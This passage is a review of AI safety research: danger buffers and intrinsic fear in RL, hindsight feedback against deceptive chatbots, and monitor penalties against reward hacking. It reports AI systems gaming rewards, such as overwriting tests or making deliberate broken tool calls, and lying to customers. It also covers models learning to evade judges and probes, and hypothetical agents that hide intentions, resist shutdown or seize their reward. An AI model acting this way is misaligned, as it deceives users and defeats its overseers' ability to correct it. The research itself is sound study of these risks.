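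2. The second network, called the fear model F, trains on equal numbers of examples from the two buffers. It learns to output the probability that a situation will soon lead to disaster.
3. The software subtracts this probability, multiplied by a fixed fear factor λ, from the DQN's target. The new target is r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′), with γ left out as in the paper. If the step itself ends in disaster, the target is r − λ.
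4. λ starts at zero and rises to its full value over a set number of steps, which made training more stable.

Disasters are rare enough that the danger buffer can keep all of them, so half of F's training examples come from dangerous situations no matter how long ago the last disaster was. If the robot drifts back towards the ledge, F lowers the robot's targets several steps before the edge, and the robot can change course without falling again.

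The researchers also tried a simpler remedy without F, replaying the disasters themselves more often, but it did no better than an ordinary DQN. They concluded that the agent needs the wider danger zone that F provides.

### What the fear can cost

Subtracting fear changes what the agent maximises, so it could make the agent worse at its task. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best ordinary policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε. Then the best policy under fear earns an average reward at most λε below the best possible.

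Fear lowers the score of the best ordinary policy by at most λε. The best policy under fear must score at least that well with fear included, and its actual reward is at least as high as its score because fear is always subtracted. This proves that it earns at most λε less reward than the best ordinary policy, or 0.005 less when λ is 0.5 and ε is 1%. A second theorem shows that the loss caused by errors in F shrinks as F trains on more examples.

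The theorem's main assumption is that a good policy rarely needs to go near danger. Lipton and colleagues' own example of a robot barber shows how this can fail. The robot gets better feedback for a closer shave, but going slightly closer than the best shave causes the worst accident. If the best policy spends most of its time near danger, ε is close to 1 and the theorem guarantees very little. An agent that clears out old database records has the same problem, because it is always a command or two away from deleting the wrong ones.

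The theorem also limits only the loss of reward, not the number of disasters, so the evidence on safety has to come from experiments.

### A hill, a pole and three Atari games

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to show the forgetting. The player stands on a slope and moves left or right by 0.01 each turn, plus some random noise. The reward equals the player's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, but a player who goes past the top falls off. A good player only has to climb to some point below the edge and turn back whenever it goes higher. The ordinary DQN learned to do this quickly, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right and kept falling off occasionally. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs.

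In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The ordinary DQN settled into a constant failure rate, while the agent with intrinsic fear did far better. With a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed often. In the bad runs, F gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mild danger from certain failure. The researchers therefore used a radius of 20.

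The Atari results were more mixed. The researchers counted each lost life as a disaster and used a radius of 5 and a factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, the agents with fear earned more reward and had fewer disasters. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time limit, while the agent with fear learned quickly. This is evidence of faster learning, but it is little evidence about forgetting, because the ordinary agent had no skill to lose. In Seaquest, the agents with fear earned much more reward but lost lives about as often. The researchers suspect that these agents accepted the deaths in exchange for points. If so, fear worked there as another penalty to weigh against reward, like those in the previous section.

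### Disasters too rare to appear

A danger buffer can preserve a disaster only after it has happened at least once. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the probability of seeing none in 10,000 attempts is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

About 37% of training runs of this length would contain no disaster, and another 37% would contain exactly one. The remaining 26% would contain two or more, making the danger look at least twice as great as it is in those runs. Agents trained in the same way could therefore learn very different levels of caution. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, an agent would need about 30,000 attempts.

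In the database example, the shortcut earned 0.4 more than honest work. If it destroyed the data once in 10,000 times, the penalty would have to exceed 4,000 to make honest work the better choice. In 37% of runs, the agent would never receive the penalty, so the size of the penalty would make no difference. If that agent then took the shortcut in a million tasks, it would destroy the data about 100 times.

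Caution makes the evidence scarcer still. If the agent takes the shortcut in only one task in a thousand, those 30,000 attempts require 30 million tasks. (How a language model weighs a rare disaster that it reads about in its context is a separate matter.)

Instead of waiting for a disaster, developers can stage it in a simulator or supply recorded examples. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach, modelled on how young animals learn fears from their parents. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal along a pavement, and stepping into the street ended the episode without a penalty. Before training, the researchers gave a separate memory network 38 short sequences of an agent approaching the street and 38 of it moving elsewhere. During training, the agent lost reward whenever its recent movements closely resembled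 the dangerous sequences.

Episodes could last up to 150 steps. They averaged 115 steps without fear and 135 with a middle threshold for how close a resemblance had to be to trigger fear, so the agent did learn some avoidance from examples alone. At the strictest threshold, which required a very close match, episodes were slightly shorter than without fear. But the agent almost never reached the goal. Average reward was about zero under every threshold, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy.

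A poorly targeted fear signal can push an agent towards the outcome it is meant to prevent. An earlier version of the method, which compared single images instead of sequences, made the agent less safe. It gave a small penalty at every step, so the agent did best by ending the episode early, and average episode length fell to 61 steps.

### Keeping old failures in the training data

Several recent methods also store unsafe experiences but use them in different ways. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to correct a tendency to underestimate costs in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, but a network estimates them at 8 and 12. A policy that minimises cost will choose the action estimated at 8, so it systematically favours actions whose danger is underestimated. Gao and colleagues found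 this bias in two standard constrained methods.

Their solution stores unsafe situations in what they call a "flashbulb memory", after people's vivid memories of shocking events, and adds a cost to new situations that resemble the stored ones. It reduced violations in simulated navigation and running tasks. Adding a constant to every cost did not work as well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so the benefit depended on adding the cost in the right places. The store holds only unsafe situations from the previous round of training, so the method helps an agent avoid recent dangers but does little to preserve its caution about older ones. The weight on the added cost also tends to shrink over time, which the researchers need for their proof that the estimates converge.

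Two robotics methods from 2026 keep examples of failure in the training data for longer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a network to predict whether a four-legged robot would stay upright over the next few steps. They kept safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and drew a fixed share of every training batch from each. Their reason was much the same as that of Lipton and colleagues. Falls become rare as the robot improves, and a predictor trained mostly on successes may lose its ability to predict them.

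Ju and colleagues also found that a predictor that looked 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best when conditions differed from training. A 50-step version was harder to train and often too cautious. In Cart-Pole, by contrast, warnings had come too late.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a humanoid robot with 29 joints. A large replay buffer retained unsafe and nearly unsafe experiences while the robot's walking policy changed. In simulation, the robot had to walk without any part of its body entering a protected area, such as the space around a person. It succeeded in 99.95% of trials, compared with 80.4% without a filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. When the researchers also pushed the robot, the filter raised the success rate from 21.5% to 85.5% but reduced the reward by about a third.

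Neither paper isolates the effect of keeping old failures. The closest test in *FAITH* removed different data, from episodes in which a cautious backup policy controlled the system. Without it, average safety in a simple simulation with one moving object fell from 100% to 84%, though results varied widely between runs. The buffer's contents matter, but this test doesn't show how much of the robots' success came from keeping data from old accidents.

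In both methods, the stored failures train a filter that stays on when the robot is deployed. Ju and colleagues also train the policy to propose actions close to the filtered ones, while Zhang and colleagues leave safety out of the policy's objective. Intrinsic fear, by contrast, has to build its warnings into the DQN's own estimates. It can therefore teach the agent a constraint, but that constraint may fade if someone later trains the agent without F.

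*Self-ReSET* (2026) applies the idea to language models. A separate safety classifier checks the model's reasoning as the model writes it. If the classifier flags the reasoning as unsafe in two consecutive checks, the software stores the reasoning up to the unsafe point in a buffer, and later training uses these passages to teach the model to recover. The buffer's contents change as the model's failures change, but they include only failures that the classifier recognises.

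Another approach protects the weights instead of the examples. Elastic weight consolidation estimates which weights mattered most for earlier tasks and penalises changes to them. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) combined this method with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour. They tested the combination on a simulated running robot with a speed limit, removing and restoring its legs during training. It reduced the total score for unsafe behaviour from 7,368 to 393 compared with ordinary training. It also reduced forgetting, measured as lost performance when an earlier condition returned, from 0.24 to 0.18.

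On a robot arm that had to work around a coffee mug, the same method cut the safety penalty by more than three-quarters, but the arm completed only 14% of its tasks, against 89% with ordinary training. Much of this improvement probably came from the arm doing very little. Coursey and colleagues describe a fundamental tension between staying safe and remembering earlier tasks, but their results vary, and some constrained methods caused no more forgetting than ordinary training did. They also measured how much agents forgot about the tasks, so the experiments do not directly show whether agents forget the safety limit.

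### Animals that keep avoiding

Learned caution can also last too long in animals. In the 1950s, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a signal warned of an electric shock. According to *Avoidance learning*, a review of theories, the dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had permanently switched off the shock. Most continued even when the experimenters began to shock them for jumping.

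One explanation for why avoidance persists is that a dog that always jumps to avoid a shock never finds out that the shocks have stopped. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* makes the same point about Wistar-Kyoto rats, an anxious strain that learns to avoid shocks almost perfectly. This explanation is incomplete, because some of these rats did reduce their avoidance by the end of a session without shocks, then avoided again on the first trial of the next session.

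The DQN and the dog both stop receiving evidence about the danger, but only the dog stays cautious. This is probably because the DQN keeps updating the weights that contain the lesson, while the dog's brain evidently preserves the lesson through a great deal of other learning. A danger buffer helps an artificial agent stay cautious like the dog, but that caution can also outlast the danger. If a company adds reliable backups that make deletions harmless, an agent that never deletes anything will not discover this, whereas an engineer could update a permission check in minutes.

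The length of training may affect how long avoidance lasts. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats learned to escape shocks by stepping onto a platform. Researchers then blocked the platform and played the warning tone without shocks for four days. Rats with 20 days of training still froze in fear more, and avoided more persistently, than rats with 8 days. However, *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* found that avoidance did not impair later learning that the tone was safe. Those rats had only two days of training, so both results may be right.

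The dogs are also an imperfect comparison for a constraint, because they learned to do something, whereas an agent with a database has to learn not to do something. Solomon (1964) complained that reviews of the field concentrated on the first kind of learning and neglected the second. In his own review of punishment, he reported that weak shocks suppress a behaviour only temporarily, while strong enough ones can suppress it completely, with no recovery. By contrast, a larger penalty has no lasting effect on the DQN once the examples are gone.

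### Whether a cost has to be felt

Some researchers argue that people avoid bad risks partly because their bodies react to them. The best-known evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, which Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but occasional large losses mean that players lose $250 overall for every ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card, but players gain $250 overall for every ten cards.

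In a 1997 study, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues measured how much players in a card game sweated before each choice. Ten healthy players began to sweat more before choosing from the bad decks, and started to avoid them, before they could explain why those decks were bad. Six patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes did not show this response and kept choosing badly, including three who could say which decks were bad. Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis proposes that past losses leave bodily signals that steer later decisions, and that knowledge may not be enough without them.

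Critics have challenged each part of this account. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players in more detail and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so their choices need not have depended on an unconscious signal. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) changed the order of the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first, and patients with similar brain damage then performed normally. Such patients may do badly with the original order because they have trouble abandoning a first impression. Other researchers found that people whose nerves controlling sweating and heart rate had failed could still do well at the task.

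In Damasio's theory, the brain can simulate a bodily reaction without the body producing one, which would explain this last finding. But this also weakens the case that a body is needed. If a simulated signal is enough, the useful part may be the stored association between a situation and a loss.

Kingson Man and Damasio extended the argument to machines in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Living things must keep conditions such as temperature and energy within certain limits or they die. Man and Damasio propose robots with a similar need, built from soft, vulnerable materials full of sensors, so that damage would matter to the machine itself. They suggest such a machine could develop something like feelings, which would give its choices meaning and help it respond to new situations.

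Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested a small part of this idea in *Need is all you need* (2022). They built an image classifier whose learning rate could rise or fall depending on the objects it recognised, so its classifications affected its ability to function. It adapted better than an ordinary classifier when the correct labels changed over time, and its advantage was greatest when they changed fastest. This supports the claim that internal regulation can make learning more flexible, but it does not show that the classifier felt anything or would respect a constraint.

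Intrinsic fear is the most direct reply to Man and Damasio. F is a network that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training subtracts a multiple of that number from a target. This stopped the agents in Adventure Seeker from falling, and its workings can be explained without referring to feeling. A defender of their view could answer that F recognises only the kinds of disaster that somebody has labelled, while a vulnerable machine might notice a new threat to itself. That is a reasonable point about generalisation, but a stored signal could also cover new threats if it learned from a wider range of examples.

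These experiments show that some learned avoidance can be explained without settling whether any AI model feels anything, which remains an open question.

A machine with something to lose may not try to prevent other people's losses. An agent that deletes a customer's database is not itself damaged. If it cared about its own survival, it might protect itself even if that harmed the customer, or resist being switched off. Man and Damasio recognise part of this problem and suggest that a feeling machine would also need empathy. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid has neither feelings nor empathy. Its definition of harm covers only the protected area, and falling over does not in itself count. When a push is too strong for the robot to keep its balance safely, the robot falls away from the person.

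## Feedback given after the outcome is known

Most of the methods described so far need the training software to record harm when it happens. But a language model's score more often comes from a rater who reads its answer before anyone has acted on it. Suppose the database agent reports on Monday that the migration is complete, and its supervisor gives it full marks. On Friday the company discovers that the migration deleted the old orders. Training on Monday's rating makes the agent more likely to repeat the deletion, whereas training on a rating given on Friday would make it less likely to.

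### The case for learning from outcomes

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) want agents to learn mainly from the effects of their actions in the world. They call the usual method "human prejudgement" because an expert judges an action without seeing its consequences. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the agent's environment. A health assistant's reward could be based on a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it instead of judging the recipe beforehand.

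Their main argument is that raters can limit an agent's ability. If raters fail to recognise a good strategy, they will score it badly, and the agent will never learn to use it. The same reasoning applies to constraints, since a rater who cannot foresee a harm cannot penalise it.

No single measurement captures everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that learns. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into one score. The agent would maximise that score, and the user's satisfaction would gradually change how the network calculates it. If an agent that makes paperclips began to alarm people, their concern could change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own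 give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that somebody still has to choose a reward that is safe to maximise. An agent rewarded for a user's steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. A language tutor could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't solve the problem, because an agent could force the user to report being satisfied. Byrnes adds that adjusting the mixture of signals doesn't help if every available mixture rewards something dangerous.

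Byrnes also objects to relying on correcting an agent after it misbehaves. Developers currently train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. A sufficiently capable agent could anticipate this and hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. If its first serious violation is to copy itself to an outside computer or edit its own reward function, a low score afterwards would come too late to correct it.

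In the comments below the essay, Byrnes accepts that delayed feedback could work well for a time. People could reward an agent by pressing a button, and press it only when they were sure they would not regret it. An agent told to earn a billion dollars would get its reward after the money had arrived and its owner had checked for foul play. Byrnes expects this to fail once the agent can seize the button. It would also fail for alignment research, because people often cannot tell whether an answer is right even after studying it.

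A commenter was more hopeful, arguing that agents that game their rewards also write papers and code that don't work, so developers might have to solve much of the problem just to make their agents more capable. Byrnes replied that the button would be enough for that. An agent trained with it would learn to produce results that satisfy its owner, without coming to care about the owner.

Silver and Sutton have replied only briefly. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said an agent that understood people's distress signals would adapt when its paperclips caused distress, but he did not "want to claim that we have the answers". Sutton replied to Byrnes on X. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he later told a conference that "fear of AI is exaggerated". Neither the podcast remarks nor the conference remark explains how to stop an agent from manipulating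 the signals meant to correct it.

Both men are now building companies around learning from experience. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's startup, Ineffable Intelligence, was valued at $5 billion by September 2026. Present experiments can show whether feedback given after an outcome works better than feedback given before it, but they cannot settle Byrnes's warning, which is about future agents that rely much more on RL than current language models do.

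### How a model can mislead its rater

The most direct test comes from *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025). In one example, a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution asks a shop's chatbot which models have it. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. If the customer rates the conversation before the television arrives, the rating depends partly on expectations the chatbot has just created.

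Let s be the true state of the world, including which televisions have 8K, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the benefit the customer will get on average from acting on that state of mind in that world. The foresight value is the benefit the customer expects:

V_foresight(z) = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

Here b(s | z) is the customer's belief about the world. The hindsight value replaces this belief with the prediction of a world model, which is a model that simulates outcomes:

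V_hindsight(z) = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

P(s | w) is the world model's prediction, and w is the information it uses, which need not include the conversation. In the second formula, the customer's state of mind still determines what the customer buys, but it no longer affects the estimate of how good the purchase will be.

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K. A suitable purchase would be worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. The chatbot falsely says that one model has 8K, and the customer, now 95% sure that it does, buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, while the hindsight value is −1. An honest answer would have led to no purchase, which is worth 0 on both measures. The lie therefore scores 0.9 higher than honesty under immediate feedback but 1 lower under hindsight feedback.

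Making raters live with the results of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so RLHS simulates the results:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision.
2. The world model generates the outcome, such as whether the television meets the user's requirement.
3. The rater sees this outcome as well as the conversation, and then gives feedback.
4. Training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make well-rated behaviour more likely.

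The world model can make mistakes, but the chatbot cannot cause them by what it tells the user, as long as the conversation is kept out of the world model's input. The chatbot therefore gains nothing from creating false hopes about the outcome. The rater still reads the conversation, however, so a charming manner could raise the chatbot's rating somewhat.

### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the user had a requirement and a choice of three options, and only the chatbot could see the full list of features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 preference pairs, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. Each pair recorded which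 of two conversations the simulated user preferred.

Some chatbots trained on preferences that the user gave before learning the outcome. Others trained with partial hindsight, where the user first learned part of the result, such as whether the chosen product met the requirement. A third group trained with oracle hindsight, where the user first learned the full result.

The researchers measured satisfaction separately from true utility. Utility was 0 for a user who bought nothing and −1 for a user whose purchase failed the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A user who paid $1,860 when a $1,438 television would have met the requirement therefore had a utility of 0.77.

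With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. The Llama-2-7B shopping chatbot, trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and utility of −0.71, on a scale from −1 to 1. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. With partial hindsight, both measures rose during training, satisfaction to 0.41 and utility to 0.18. Llama-3-8B showed the same split between satisfaction and utility when it gave advice on restaurants and courses, and hindsight again improved utility.

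A developer who looked only at the final satisfaction scores would have chosen the chatbot that misled most of its customers. Stronger optimisation also did more harm. Under immediate feedback, utility was −0.51 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the preference pairs without a separate reward model, and −0.71 with PPO. With partial hindsight, utility was 0.18 with both methods.

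The world model did not have to be especially good. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training, utility under PPO was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 with the much larger world model. This supports the claim that independence from the chatbot's advice matters more than perfect accuracy. However, these outcomes were easy to simulate because they depended mostly on whether a product had a particular feature.

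### When people took the advice

Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama-3-8B shopping chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used the version trained with immediate feedback. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy one. They immediately rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and could keep it or return it. Finally, all participants rated the service again.

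| Measure | Trained with immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots almost the same rating until they knew what they had bought. For the chatbot trained with immediate feedback, the first rating had no significant correlation with true utility, so asking more people for their first impressions would not have exposed the problem. The study's main weakness is that participants chose imaginary products to meet requirements the researchers had assigned. They earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work and lost nothing by choosing badly.

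In a separate check on the simulated user, 30 people judged each of 10 scenarios, and the majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B's preference every time. This is some evidence that the model can stand in for people on shopping decisions, but ten scenarios are too few to establish that it could do so on harder ones.

The effects of training extended beyond shopping. On TruthfulQA, a test designed to draw out false answers, the chatbot trained with hindsight was more accurate than the one trained with immediate feedback. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up information. The original Llama-3-8B scored 57% on its question-answering part, compared with 50% after shopping training with immediate feedback and 58% after shopping training with hindsight. Most of the gap between the two trained versions came from the harm done by immediate feedback.

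The gains over the original model were larger on TrustLLM, another set of tests. The average score for avoiding made-up information was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. The chatbot trained with hindsight also refused 71% of requests for private information, up from 62% for the original, although the hindsight training contained only shopping conversations.

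This is evidence that feedback about consequences can change behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It is weaker evidence of a learned constraint, because a model gains little by giving a false answer on these benchmarks. Liang and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement persisted after further fine-tuning.

Partial hindsight also allowed a subtler kind of deception. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended one for $950 and called it the only suitable option, although it had information about another for $770. The simulated outcome showed the customer that the dishwasher had adjustable racks, but not that a cheaper one did too, so the rater could not penalise the omission.

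### Who bears the cost

In these experiments, bad advice leaves the customer, not the chatbot, with the wrong television and a financial loss. PPO gives the chatbot a lower score, while DPO gives no score and instead adjusts the chatbot to make the rejected answer less likely. This was enough to make the chatbots more honest, but the method depends on training data that accurately represents the customer's loss.

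Grounded rewards can just as easily measure somebody else's gain. A shop could use sales as the reward, one of the signals on Silver and Sutton's list. Sales are a real outcome, known only afterwards, but the lie about the television increases them. Byrnes's objection about choosing the reward therefore applies even to an ordinary sales assistant. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a related problem, the misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences. Developers have to decide whose outcome the reward measures, as well as when to measure it.

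### Feedback from real use

Ratings from real users show a similar gap between first impressions and later judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the model risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic says severe potential for distortion appeared in about 0.01% to 0.1% of conversations, depending on the kind of distortion. The Decoder reports that users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on what Claude told them, and some users expressed regret.

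People who had adopted false beliefs were the exception, and they kept rating the conversations favourably. Hindsight helps only if the person finds out what went wrong. A customer who never checks the resolution of a new television may stay satisfied for years.

Some companies already train agents on users' reactions. Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards, and can release an updated model every five hours. The company reported that after this training, Composer's edits lasted in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but Cursor measured them among people doing real work.

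Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by deliberately making broken tool calls, because Cursor's software originally discarded any example that contained one. Cursor argues that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that each attempt to game the reward works like a bug report. This is reasonable for failures that somebody notices, but a five-hour training cycle is better suited to consequences that appear quickly. If Composer writes a security flaw that nobody discovers for six months, it will have gone through hundreds of updates before anyone can penalise the flaw.

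### Slow, severe and unpredictable harms

Simulation can shorten the wait, but a rater still has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if a simulation stops after N steps, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the error in comparing two chatbots is at most γ^(N+1) of the full range of possible utility. With γ = 0.9, looking 50 steps ahead leaves an error of at most 0.5%. With γ = 0.99, which gives much more weight to the distant future, the limit is 60%. A short simulation is therefore adequate for advice about a television, but could miss most of the harm from bad medical or financial advice.

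The proof also assumes that the future shown to the rater is accurate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to the world model may not capture the causes and effects in a long, multi-stage process. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, which introduces a podcast about their new company, Oak Lab, summarises their broader view that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. On this view, an agent has to keep correcting its approximations through real experience.

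Real experience, however, exposes people to harm and gives the agent a chance to tamper with the evidence. An agent that deletes records might also delete the log that would have revealed the loss. The chatbots in the RLHS experiments could not alter the simulated outcome, which is a considerable advantage of simulation. Simulation also lets developers show a rater a severe outcome without anyone being hurt. However, a realistic simulator will produce rare disasters only as often as they happen in reality, unless someone deliberately adds more.

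*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) applies training on predicted harm outside shopping advice, to models that read images as well as text. The usual mathematical description of text generation ends with the last token. *OOD-MMSafe* adds a state for the physical or social consequence of the complete answer, so that safety training can target the consequence as well as the wording. This could help when a polite answer to an innocent question would lead someone to do something dangerous. The consequence is still predicted, so the training can be no better than the prediction.

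Developers sometimes cannot obtain a reliable outcome. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, propose attaching to each training example a written description of how trustworthy its feedback is. When developers deploy the model, they tell it that a highly reliable monitor is assessing its answers. They hope the model will have learned how the answers a good judge would approve differ from those that please a poor one. Harris and colleagues tested the method with deliberately flawed feedback, which rewarded bias in one setting and agreement with the user in another. The method does not require simulating the future, but the model's good behaviour depends partly on the statement about the monitor in its context.

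Larger models should make better simulators than the ones Liang and colleagues used, but they may also be more persuasive advisers. A simulator can't predict a loss that its information does not reveal. If it has no record that the old database holds the only copy of the orders, it may predict that deleting them will do no harm, and a rater who sees that prediction will approve the deletion.

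## Penalties that depend on catching the behaviour

When developers penalise a language model for bad behaviour, a detector usually decides which outputs receive the penalty. This training monitor may be a second language model, a small classifier or a set of rules. If m is 1 when the monitor flags an output and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = r − λm

where r is the score for the task and λ is the size of the penalty. The formula has no term for harm. A harmless output loses reward if the monitor flags it, and a harmful one keeps its full reward if the monitor misses it.

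If a judge reads the database agent's commands and flags any that destroy data, training favours whatever completes the migration without a flag. The agent can do this by repairing the records, or by destroying them in a way the judge doesn't recognise.

### Three tasks with flawed scoring

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested how well penalties prevent it in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks and did nothing beforehand to encourage it to cheat.

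| Task | Reward | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.0 for passing every test, 0.5 for code that compiles | The model's code can replace the tests |
| Medical chat | 1.0 for agreeing with a physician, 0.5 for agreeing only with the patient's wrong guess | Agreeing with the patient earns partial credit |
| Biography | Points for detail, accuracy and quality | Detail counts double, even if the facts are false |

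One of their monitors was an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it writes. They trained it on other datasets, such as examples of deception for the coding task. The other was a judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, which scored each answer from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking. Its instructions described reward hacking in general but did not reveal the flaw. On the coding task, a flag from either monitor reduced the reward by 3.0, as much as a correct solution added.

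The researchers ran every setup ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. They counted a coding run as a failure if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its original level.

All ten coding runs without a monitor ended in reward hacking, and so did most runs with a simple penalty. Training against the judge left models only slightly better at solving problems than before, and training against the probe left them slightly worse.

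The models had learned to avoid detection. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues checked with other judges, the original judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same models. Checking the finished model with a different judge would therefore have given a developer only limited protection.

A model can also learn to avoid being flagged by a monitor even if it never misbehaves. In one run, the model never hacked, but a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of its answers early in training. By the end, the model had learned to produce answers that the probe almost never flagged. A drop in alarms is therefore weak evidence about what a model is doing.

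### Why random errors do less damage

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by taking the right answer and replacing it with the wrong one at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The model could not exploit these errors because they followed no pattern. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved what the model learned about coding at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

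The average rewards help to explain the result for the 90% monitor. A successful hack earns 3.5, which is 3.0 for appearing to pass the tests and 0.5 for compiling. Nine times in ten the monitor catches it and subtracts 3.0:

hacking: 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and, at the stage of training when hacking tends to take off, solves the problem about 35% of the time. The monitor wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten:

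honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Honest work has the higher expected reward, so training favours it. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for the break-even penalty, except that false alarms now reduce the reward for honesty. With a 70% monitor, the expected reward is 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for honesty, so training favours hacking.

A monitor can have high overall accuracy and still miss many hacks. Before training, the judge classified 86% of test examples correctly but caught only 67% of hacks. The probe classified 76% correctly and caught 51% of hacks. At those rates, the average reward for hacking would be about 1.5 under the judge and 2.0 under the probe, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 for honest attempts. The simple penalties were therefore too weak to make honest attempts more rewarding than hacking, even before the models learned to avoid detection.

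This suggests that some of the failures came from missed hacks rather than exploitable errors. But it cannot explain why the judge did no better than the simulated 70% monitor, which gave hacking a much larger advantage. Most likely, the judge's errors followed a pattern and the model learned to exploit it. Once that happens, a monitor catches a smaller share of hacks than it did at first. If its catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, the average reward for hacking would rise from 0.8 to 2.0.

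### Better monitors and easier problems

Wong and colleagues got much better results with a second coding probe, which they trained on hacks from three earlier runs. It detected 92% of hacks in testing. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe, none ended in hacking. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, although those models again showed signs of learning to avoid detection. Developers can build such a probe only after they have seen the hack, and repeating runs would probably cost too much in large-scale training.

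More capable judges also held up better during training, although four judges had scored similarly in tests beforehand. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B. Letting the judges reason before scoring helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

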